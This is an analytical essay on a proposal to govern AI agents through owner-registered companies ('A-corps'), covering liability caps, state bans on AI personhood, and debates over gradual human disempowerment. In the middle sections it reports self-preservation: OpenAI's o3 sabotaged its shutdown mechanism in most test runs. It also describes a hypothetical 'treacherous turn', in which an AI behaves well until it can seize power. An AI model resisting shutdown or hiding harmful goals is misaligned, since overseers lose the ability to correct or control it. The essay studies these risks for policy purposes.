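"Thick" identity picks out a lasting agent whose goals are coherent enough for legal penalties to influence it. The paper argues that the law will need this too, because even a careful, solvent owner who is easy to find may be unable to foresee what an agent will do. It compares the owner to an employer whose employee commits a murder. The employer may deserve some blame for poor supervision, but the law also punishes the employee, who could have chosen not to commit it.

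A penalty works only if it reaches the right agent. The paper imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If the twins want the same thing and don't mind which of them gets it, Anna will willingly take the blame while Betty carries on. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one agent in the second.

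### Why agents are hard to count

Unlike a person, an AI agent can be copied many times in seconds. Each copy may include the original's whole conversation or only its underlying model. If a court orders the original to stop, it is unclear whether the order covers the copies.

Agents can also combine their work. In the homeowner's case, agents built on several companies' models settled on the plan together, so perhaps no single agent chose it. In a swarm, temporary helpers do small parts of the job and then disappear. An agent that lasts may change completely as its developer replaces the model and its memory fills with new material.

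This makes thin identity hard because one helper may take instructions from several people's agents, and a dishonest agent can use another's name. Thick identity is harder still because an investigator would need to know which copies share goals, and nobody can read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers in its model. Behaviour is a weak guide to those goals because two agents can do the same thing for different reasons.

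### How an A-corp would work

The A-corp is meant to avoid these questions by having the law apply to one company, however many AI agents it contains. For example, a retired travel agent might want to own a holiday business and leave the work to AI.

1. The owner registers the A-corp, goes on record as its owner, and gives it $50,000.
2. A public registry gives the company a number and stores a public key that anyone can use to check its digital signature.
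3. The owner gives an AI manager the company's certificate, with the private key that produces the signature. The manager can now do anything the company may lawfully do.
4. The manager takes on subordinate agents and gives each a token with limited permissions. One may compare hotels but not book them. Another may spend up to $2,000 a booking until 30 June.
5. An airline that receives an order checks the signature and the token's limits against the registry. An order above the limit fails.
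6. The company owns what it earns, and the manager can spend the money on the business, including on more computing power.
7. If a booking goes wrong, the family sues the A-corp, and a court can seize its assets. The signatures show which token authorised the booking, and the registry shows who owns the company.

Anything signed with a valid token is the company's own act, so the company cannot argue that a subordinate exceeded its instructions. That would help the glove supplier whose contract depended on whether the dental practice's agent had authority to accept a year of deliveries, because the supplier could look up the agent's limit. But it is hard on the owner, because an attacker who hijacks the manager can spend everything the company has, and the law would treat the spending as authorised.

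Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose whom to deal with, and a money launderer may prefer an agent nobody can trace. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require agents to use A-corps for economically significant transactions, and require businesses to check the credentials. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. This seems wiser than requiring a small business to form a company to buy routine supplies.

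### Why an AI manager might obey the law

The argument is that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and cannot run at all without computing power. If an A-corp breaks a contract or injures someone, a court takes some of those resources away. An AI manager therefore has a reason to avoid causing harm even if it doesn't value the law itself.

The manager also has a reason to be careful about sharing control. In one of the paper's examples, an agent told to book a flight to Istanbul runs an A-corp, and a copy told to book one to Copenhagen asks to join. If the manager hands over full control, the copy can spend the company's money on the wrong trip, and the manager has no legal remedy. The manager would do better to start by letting the copy compare taxi prices, then widen its permissions if it proves reliable. Over time, the agents with real power in the company should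 be those that share its goals. A court could then influence all of them by penalising the company, without knowing how many there are.

Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agent. The proposed remedy is selection among companies, in which an A-corp whose agents work against each other wastes its money and closes, while better-organised ones survive.

But selection favours companies that keep their money, and those are not always the companies that obey the law. A company pays damages only if a victim notices the harm and sues. Participants in Project Deal barely noticed when a weaker agent got them worse prices, so an A-corp that quietly overcharged every customer by $2 might well outlast an honest competitor. An owner can also keep a badly run company alive by putting in more money.

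### Do agents look after their money?

Arbel and colleagues say their argument about incentives does not require software to feel ambition or fear. It assumes only that an agent pursues a goal and changes course when the consequences change. Their online simulation lets readers watch language models respond to shifting legal penalties. This is a good answer to the worry about feelings, but it is weaker evidence about deterrence, because a model can respond much more easily to a penalty described in a prompt than to a lawsuit that may arrive two years later, when the company has replaced the model.

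Agents that ran businesses have often managed their own funds badly. Project Vend's shopkeeper sold goods at a loss, and in the *Agent Bazaar* simulation the prospect of bankruptcy did not stop most firms run by Gemini 3 Flash from driving themselves out of business in a price war. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived, so better models may fit the theory more closely.

The theory also assumes that the manager has something to lose when its company closes. Arbel and colleagues discuss a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often if the prompt said the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies. They think an A-corp can govern agents whether or not they do this, provided the copies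 are all inside the same A-corp.

That condition will often fail, because one popular model could run thousands of A-corps. If any copy could pursue the model's goals, it loses little when a court takes all of one company's money, since the other copies can continue pursuing them. An agent whose only job is to book one flight may have even less use for the company's money once the flight is booked.

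### When the company cannot pay

Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, as in an ordinary corporation, so owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could still make an owner pay personally in some cases, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The usual grounds include hiding a fraud behind the company, mixing its money with the owner's, and giving it too little capital. An owner who ordered wrongdoing by the company would also be liable.

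Suppose a faulty update leaves the holiday company owing 1,000 families a total of $900,000. It has only $50,000, so each family gets $50 at most. They may get less, because lenders with security over the company's assets are usually paid first in a bankruptcy.

The cap also weakens deterrence. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a faulty update like this one, and testing every update would prevent it for $10,000 a year. Testing is well worth the money because it prevents an average loss of $90,000 a year. But the company can lose only its $50,000 in assets, an average of $5,000 a year, so a manager protecting the company's money would skip the tests. The company would need more than $100,000 in assets before testing saved it money. The loss of future profits might change the calculation, but not by much if the owner can start another company the next day.

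In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why a minimum capital rule might not ensure that victims are paid. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. Suppose a company with $1 million serves 20 cities, and a mistake in one city causes $600,000 of harm, which it can pay in full. If the owner had instead set up a separate company with $50,000 for each city, the victims would get $50,000 and could not claim the other $950,000, although every company met a $50,000 minimum.

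Human owners have done this too. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, a taxi owner divided a fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, all carrying the minimum insurance. A pedestrian hit by one of the cabs sued the owner, but the court held that thin insurance alone was not enough to pierce the veil. Courts would have to be much stricter with A-corps for this exception to protect victims. Arbel and colleagues want them to be, and they also expect registration and capital costs to discourage splitting. They point out that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T would need people to run them, while software could manage a million small companies fairly cheaply.

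Zucca also notes that a single defect can affect every entity using the same model. The developer's incentives then matter most, but under current rules it bears only a small part of the harm. Closing the 20 companies would not fix the model, and the developer could keep selling it to others.

An owner may also withdraw the company's money before anyone sues. Arbel and colleagues suggest that managers might reward useful agents by letting them spend some of the company's resources on their own goals, but they accept that an owner might prefer to pay everything out as dividends and close the company. Creditors can sometimes recover money that was paid out to keep it from them, but an AI manager still has less reason to protect money that the owner is about to withdraw.

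Their main defence of the cap is that punishing owners for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. This is only partly right, because an owner who can't control each booking still decides whether to run the business and how large to make it, and full liability would make the owner weigh the harm in that decision. The families also need their $900 whether or not anyone could have prevented the error. Arbel and colleagues are open to changing their minds, and say the law could widen the exceptions or even remove the cap. Compulsory insurance for the full loss could be a good compromise if insurers could cope with many claims at once.

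An A-corp would leave some victims worse off than they are under present law. If the dental practice's agent crashes a small shop's website today, the shop can try to sue the practice. If the agent had worked through an A-corp with $1,500 in the bank, the shop might have to prove fraud or another exception before it could reach the practice's own money.

### If an AI manager turns on people

An AI might behave well for years and pursue harmful goals only once it was powerful enough to succeed. Researchers call this a "treacherous turn". An A-corp could help the AI gain that power by letting it build up wealth lawfully. Arbel and colleagues respond that an AI with such goals would seek resources anyway, and that courts can seize money held in a registered company. They add that an agent with a lawful way to pursue its goals gains less from rebelling, and that other A-corps would have reason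 to protect the markets they profit from.

The argument about seizure is convincing for money in a bank, but less so for an attack that happens faster than a court can act. The hope that A-corps would police each other depends on their running on different models. If most ran on the same few, many might become harmful at the same time. The paper acknowledges that A-corps cannot solve the whole problem.

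They answer the objection that A-corps could gradually take economic power from people by arguing that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that voters could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds.

### What company law already allows

An AI system cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation, because state law requires directors to be natural persons. It can still do much of the work of running a company, as the agent at Andon Market does. But current law does not provide an official key that would make every act signed by the AI manager binding.

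The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that US law may already permit a company with no people in it. The founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, and writes an operating agreement that commits the LLC to follow the decisions of a piece of software. The founder then leaves. If the LLC survives without members, the software controls an entity that can own property and make contracts.

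One objection is that LLC laws commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern responds that a well-drafted agreement can override such rules in some states. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement, since legislators probably did not intend to let software own itself. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, wants to ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that such companies would be useful mostly for crime and could move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues think governments could limit this by controlling access to American customers and computing power.

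LoPucki's objection is stronger against memberless companies than against A-corps. An A-corp must have an identifiable human owner whom investigators can question, whereas a memberless company that runs out of money has no owner to pursue. Xu would remove the human sponsor by letting agents hold their own assets on a blockchain, but concedes that nobody can fine or imprison an agent "in any meaningful way".

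Wyoming and Tennessee legally recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which usually run on a blockchain, and allow members to govern them through an algorithm. Arbel and colleagues see these laws as a useful precedent but would not copy the technology, because blockchain projects often let participants stay anonymous.

### State laws against AI personhood

Many scholars and legislators think responsibility should always rest with people. Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the key question for the law was how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause harm. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that legal personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and they recommend control by natural persons and a registration system. Arbel and colleagues propose to deal with the swarm-like nature of AI systems by putting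 the swarm inside a company, but Hoel and Aguirre see the same problem as a reason to deny personhood.

State legislators often have the simpler worry that companies will blame their software. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Sponsors in Tennessee also mentioned AI robots being appointed as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

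| State | What the law or bill says about AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Cannot be a legal person | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Cannot be a legal person | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Cannot be a legal person | Law since 2024, challenged in court |
| Tennessee | "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Cannot be a legal person | Passed the House 94–2, then stalled in the Senate |
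| Missouri | Cannot be a person, company director or manager, or own property | Died in May 2026 |
| Ohio | Cannot be a person, lead a business, own property or bear liability | Unlikely to pass in 2026 |
| Kentucky | Cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

Tennessee's law became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's bill got no further than the Senate's general order on 21 April, according to PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546*. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that its sponsor may bring back some of his AI proposals. Missouri's House bill won a committee vote 10–0 but later failed, which the legislative tracker Ungovr attributes to pressure from the Trump administration to leave AI regulation to the federal government and to fears of losing nearly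 $900 million in rural broadband funds. Ohio's bill was in a House committee in March, and Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported on 9 November that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for AI rules. The newest of these measures is a proposed Kentucky law, which James (2026) describes in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

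Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, objects that such laws settle the question permanently while the science is still changing. He suggests that they expire after ten years, so that legislators would have to vote again. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, is challenging Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June.

These laws might not stop an A-corp. The legal person in an A-corp is the company, not the software, so a rule like Tennessee's, which only says that software is not a person, could have no effect on the arrangement. The Ohio and Missouri bills went further. Ohio's would bar AI from leading a business, according to the official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), which appears to rule out an AI manager. But an owner could probably comply by appointing a human director who approved whatever the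 software recommended. The director would then have formal authority over the company but very little effective authority.

A ban on AI personhood also leaves the liability cap in place, because an owner can already put a thinly funded LLC between themselves and an agent that isn't a legal person. One of Missouri's failed bills, SB 859, addressed this more directly. According to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, it would have let courts pierce the corporate veil under certain conditions and make parent companies pay for harm caused by AI. A rule like that could have made the owner of the 20 small companies liable, regardless of the legal status of the software that ran them.

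## Whether people will keep these roles as agents improve

Even if a law requires a human director, software may still make the decisions. Approvers and owners could similarly keep their titles as agents improve but lose the knowledge, time and power to do their jobs. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and what would count as losing control.

### The case that people will steer

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change work as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They first set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In a July 2026 talk published in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan divides software engineering into three layers. Deciding means working out what customers need and planning how to provide it. Executing means writing and debugging the code. Delivering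 includes testing, maintenance, and understanding the product well enough to be accountable for it.

AI is shrinking the middle layer, execution, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. If AI wrote all the code instantly, an engineer could finish at most 50% more projects, because the other two-thirds of each project would take as long as before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September. That figure describes execution and doesn't show who decided what to build.

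Purchasing for the dental practice's second clinic can be split in much the same way. An agent could collect quotes and place orders, while the manager decides what the clinic needs and answers to the dentists if it opens without gloves.

Narayanan expects the change to take decades because organisations adapt slowly. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric power and changing nothing else, which did not work. The gains came after they rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took 40 years. Narayanan also cites cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers grew. But US teller employment later fell as customers moved online, so a job that survives one wave of automation can still shrink in a later one.

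Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. That role depends on people with AI continuing to do better than AI alone. Narayanan thinks they can, because learning and tools limit human performance more than biology does, and AI is a tool. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a chess program seemed better than the program alone, but it is now unclear whether the person adds anything.

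Unlike chess, though, most management has no fixed rules or clear winner. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. That claim looks less secure after the autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that these breakthroughs have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent. However, a computer can check a mathematical proof, whereas there is no way to check today whether a glove supplier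 will still be reliable in three years.

Narayanan's position is partly a recommendation, so the forecast depends partly on whether people act on it. Narayanan calls it dystopian for AI to own and run companies and to hire and fire people, even if the AI behaves well, and thinks preventing this will take policy and hard political work. Narayanan also concedes that human control might become impossible in some distant future. A month after the talk, Andon Labs announced that its AI shop manager had dismissed someone, although people reviewed the decision.

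### How people could lose influence and keep their property

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any rebellion by AI, and even if each system did what its user asked. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought.
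2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for most of that labour and thought.
3. Competition pushes companies and countries to hand decisions to AI, and those that keep strict human oversight fall behind.
4. As institutions depend less on people, people lose influence over them, even if they still own property and vote.
5. Institutions fail to correct one another, because companies can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

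As a result, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently. A milder version, "relative disempowerment", could look like prosperity. For example, people might direct $90 of every $100 spent in an economy, with AI systems directing the rest. If the economy then grew tenfold and people directed $200 of the new $1,000, they would have more than twice as much to spend, but their share would have fallen from 90% to 20%, and suppliers would have less reason to care what they want.

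The argument for why nobody might stop this is persuasive. A practice manager who lets an agent choose the suppliers saves an hour a week. The manager has no reason to think about the total effect of a million similar choices, and refusing would change almost nothing.

### What evidence bears on the argument

Most of these steps are empirical claims. On the first, Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Both figures show how much the economy still depends on people. A sharp fall in labour's share would support the second step, but a steady share would not prove that workers still make the important decisions.

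The evidence is mixed on whether competition will push companies to drop human oversight. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so a company that dropped human approval for that task would lose little. But Andon Labs' shops needed frequent human help and still lost money. Cutting oversight is also less of an advantage where the law makes a company pay for its agents' errors.

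Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies can use their money to change the law. They cite the tobacco industry, which influenced policy and public attitudes for decades. That example gives some hope, because governments eventually regulated tobacco heavily anyway.

People may hand over decisions before competition forces them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these conversations more favourably than average. The increase could reflect a change in who submitted ratings,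 and the findings don't show how businesses use agents.

The same researchers caution that people can defer to a machine without losing control. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars still reaches the place they chose. By that standard, the practice manager gives up nothing important by letting the agent buy towels, as long as it buys what the practice would want.

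For the fourth step, Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on evidence from "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from taxpayers, so they can be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it remained a democracy after finding oil. It already had strong democratic institutions, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the dependence on taxpayers that helped create them. But even an oil state needs human officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and there is no precedent for a government that can replace them too.

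### Reasons for keeping a person

An intermediate view is that people and AI will work together for a limited period, perhaps 10 to 20 years, until human involvement adds nothing or makes the result worse. How long people keep a role would then depend on why they have it.

Comparative advantage gives economists one reason to expect some human work to survive even if machines do everything better. Suppose that in an hour an agent can process 1,000 orders or make ten calls to suppliers, while a human buyer can process ten orders or make five calls. The agent gives up 100 orders for each call it makes, but the buyer gives up only two, so a company short of computing power should give the calls to the buyer. This doesn't guarantee the buyer a decent wage or any authority over what the company orders. If the agent costs $1 an hour, it can make five calls for 50 cents, so the company has no reason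 to pay the buyer more than that for an hour's calls.

Customers may also prefer to have a person in these roles. People still watch human chess players, although computers play better, and some pay extra for handmade furniture. But tastes can change, and few people are likely to pay more for routine purchases, such as paper towels, because a person ordered them.

Others hold that a person should make certain decisions however good the machine is. They may think that only people can be morally responsible, or that people should be judged only by other people. Either view is a plausible reason to keep a manager in charge of dismissals. An argument based on results could stop holding as agents improve. For example, someone who wants a human manager because people explain their decisions better would have to reconsider if an agent's explanations became clearer and more accurate.

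| Reason for keeping a person | What could end it |
|---|---|
| The person catches mistakes that the agent misses | An automated check that catches more |
| The person is cheaper than the computing power | Cheaper computing |
| Customers like dealing with a person | A change in taste, or a large difference in price |
| The law requires a person | Repeal, or approval that becomes a formality |
| A person ought to decide | A change in moral views |

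People harmed by an agent need someone who can pay, but an owner or insurer can pay without having made any of the decisions. Liability law could therefore hold people accountable for agents long after they stop directing them.

### Could a rule requiring a person survive competition?

Aviation has both kept and dropped such requirements. Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that new jets, such as the Boeing 767, could fly safely with a crew of two, and the engineer's job gradually disappeared. US airlines must still fly with at least two pilots. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency found it could not show that having one pilot at the controls during cruise was as safe as having two. Airlines had a financial reason to want smaller crews in both cases, but regulators' judgement of the safety evidence seems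 to have decided which job survived.

Bans on self-service petrol show that a rule can also survive without much of a safety case. New Jersey banned self-service in 1949 and Oregon in 1951. Oregon relaxed its ban in stages and allowed self-service statewide in 2023. New Jersey kept its ban, although drivers elsewhere had been filling their own tanks for decades. Every station in New Jersey has to pay attendants, so none can undercut local competitors by doing without them, and few drivers will cross a state line for cheaper petrol.

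Software can cross a border much more easily. The wholesaler's 12,000 daily transactions are worth about $715,000. If the law required people to review all of them, the reviews would cost $30,000 a day, or about 4% of the transactions' value. A foreign competitor without such a rule could undercut the wholesaler by roughly that much, a serious advantage in a business with thin margins. Reviewing only the 120 largest purchases would cost $300 a day, or 0.04%, so a rule limited to those is much more likely to survive.

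Countries can reduce this problem by applying their rules to foreign companies that serve their residents, as the EU AI Act does in some cases, but they have less power over military competition. Mills reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. This is an example of the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it affects a decision that many people would most like to reserve for humans.

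A rule can also remain in force but become ineffective. If the law required a person to approve every transaction but set no limit on workload, the wholesaler could comply by giving all 12,000 to one employee, who would have 2.4 seconds for each.

Narayanan and Kapoor would drop some rules that require a person to do a particular task. With Bommasani, they criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want people to keep control of organisations, which is compatible with dropping many of these rules.

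### Whether owners and voters would still decide

An owner can replace a company's managers, sell the company or close it, and could use the same powers against an AI manager. But many people already own shares through investment funds, which gives them income but almost no say in what the companies do. An owner who learned about a business only through its agents would be in a similar position.

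Ownership also doesn't help people who own very little. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Someone who lost their wages and had no investments would need government support. This would relieve poverty but leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

People can vote whether or not they are economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut pensions because so many retired people vote. This is a good reason to doubt that political influence would vanish along with wages. It is not conclusive, because retired people live in countries that still need human workers and officials.

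Voters could also keep the power to choose politicians while the politicians lost control of policy. Kulveit and colleagues describe leaders who rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones. A minister could reject every option the software prepared and never hear of a better one, like the shopper whose agent offers only unsuitable televisions.

Owners and voters keep effective authority only if they have some information that doesn't come from the agents, can understand it, and can realistically replace the agents. The difficulty of replacing them may be easy to overlook. Narayanan warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for work they have not mastered and then lose what little skill they had. If a company's staff had forgotten how to buy gloves, it could replace its purchasing agent only with another agent.

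### The public dispute in November 2026

On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees believed people would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Advocates of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the software is safer. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, but had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

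Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that automation might need to slow or stop where it threatened severe job losses or where AI helped build its successors without enough human supervision. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

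Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Unlike a legal requirement for human approval, such limits would protect human roles that depend on capability, but they would be hard to maintain if some developers ignored them.

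Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people expect this because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. Ball (2026) notes in *The Silent Consensus* that these are his personal views and not necessarily OpenAI's. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports similar resignation from an employee of a large AI lab, who said that rule by AI was not the outcome they preferred but that they could see no alternative. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of what a whole industry thinks, but believing the outcome is inevitable could discourage people from trying to prevent it.

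On 30 November, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to seek an international agreement when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Such an agreement could weaken the competitive pressure on each country, provided it defined control precisely enough for someone to notice a breach.

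None of these statements defines what control means for a purchase. All three companies sell AI that acts for its users, and OpenAI wants people to eventually let AI make purchases within limits they have set. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. His complaint has some merit, although he also has a commercial interest in making it.

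Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing becomes less clear as agents spread. An agent that sets prices in one shop is completing a task. If copies of it set prices in half the shops in a country, they affect what millions of people can afford, and nobody has voted on the instructions. Whether that counts as governing probably depends on whether shoppers, competitors and regulators can still change the result.

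### Forecasts that measure different things

Forecasts of when people will lose control are hard to compare because they use different criteria. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective", in which AI automates most AI research within a few years and transforms the world soon afterwards. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that in "five or 10 or 20 years" nobody will understand what is happening in finance, politics or science.

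| View | Timing | What it treats as control |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence perspective | Automated AI research within a few years | Concerns what AI can do more than who holds authority |
| Harari | A fear for the next 5 to 20 years | People understand the systems around them |
| A limited period of joint work | About 10 to 20 years | People still improve the result |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Work reorganised over a couple of decades, with people in charge | People direct AI and answer for what it does |
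| Kulveit and colleagues | No date | People can command resources and influence outcomes |

A purchasing manager in 2040 might set a yearly budget and be able to switch the agents off, but have no idea why they chose any supplier. People who had all predicted this could still disagree about whether the manager was in control. Someone who counts the off switch as control would say the manager still had it. Harari would say the manager had lost it, and Narayanan, who includes understanding in the work of delivering, would probably object too.

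Narayanan and people who expect superintelligence soon disagree about the facts. Narayanan accepts that a company might build AI that improves itself, but argues that clinical trials, regulation and reorganising companies would still take years. The others expect superintelligence to remove or get around most of those delays.

### Observations that would favour each view

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much AI spends without supervision. So far, AI does very little unsupervised spending in consumer shopping, because agents make a tiny share of purchases and people approve some of those.

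| What to watch | Would favour lasting human control | Would favour declining human control |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that cut human review | They lose more from errors than they save | They outgrow careful competitors even after paying for their errors |
| People with agents, compared with agents alone | Together they do better on open-ended work | Agents do as well or better alone |
| Decisions that overseers change | The changes improve results | The changes stop, or make results worse |
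| Jobs in deciding and delivering | They grow as AI takes over execution | They shrink along with execution |
| Laws that require a person | Countries adopt compatible rules and limit workloads | Countries waive the rules to attract business |
| Owners who disagree with their agents | They can change course at a reasonable cost | They can't judge the advice or do without it |

If people and AI will work together only for a limited period, the results should match the middle column for some years and then the right column. Good results in 2030 would therefore not show that Narayanan and Kapoor were right about 2045. It would be more informative to track whether the benefit of adding a person shrinks each year in the same kind of work.

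A company could test whether human oversight is worthwhile by randomly assigning some purchases to agents working alone and the rest to agents with a human overseer, then comparing the full cost a year later, including the cost of late deliveries and disputes. It would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of agents. It would also need to count costs to customers and suppliers, or it might conclude that oversight was worthless when the benefits had gone to them.
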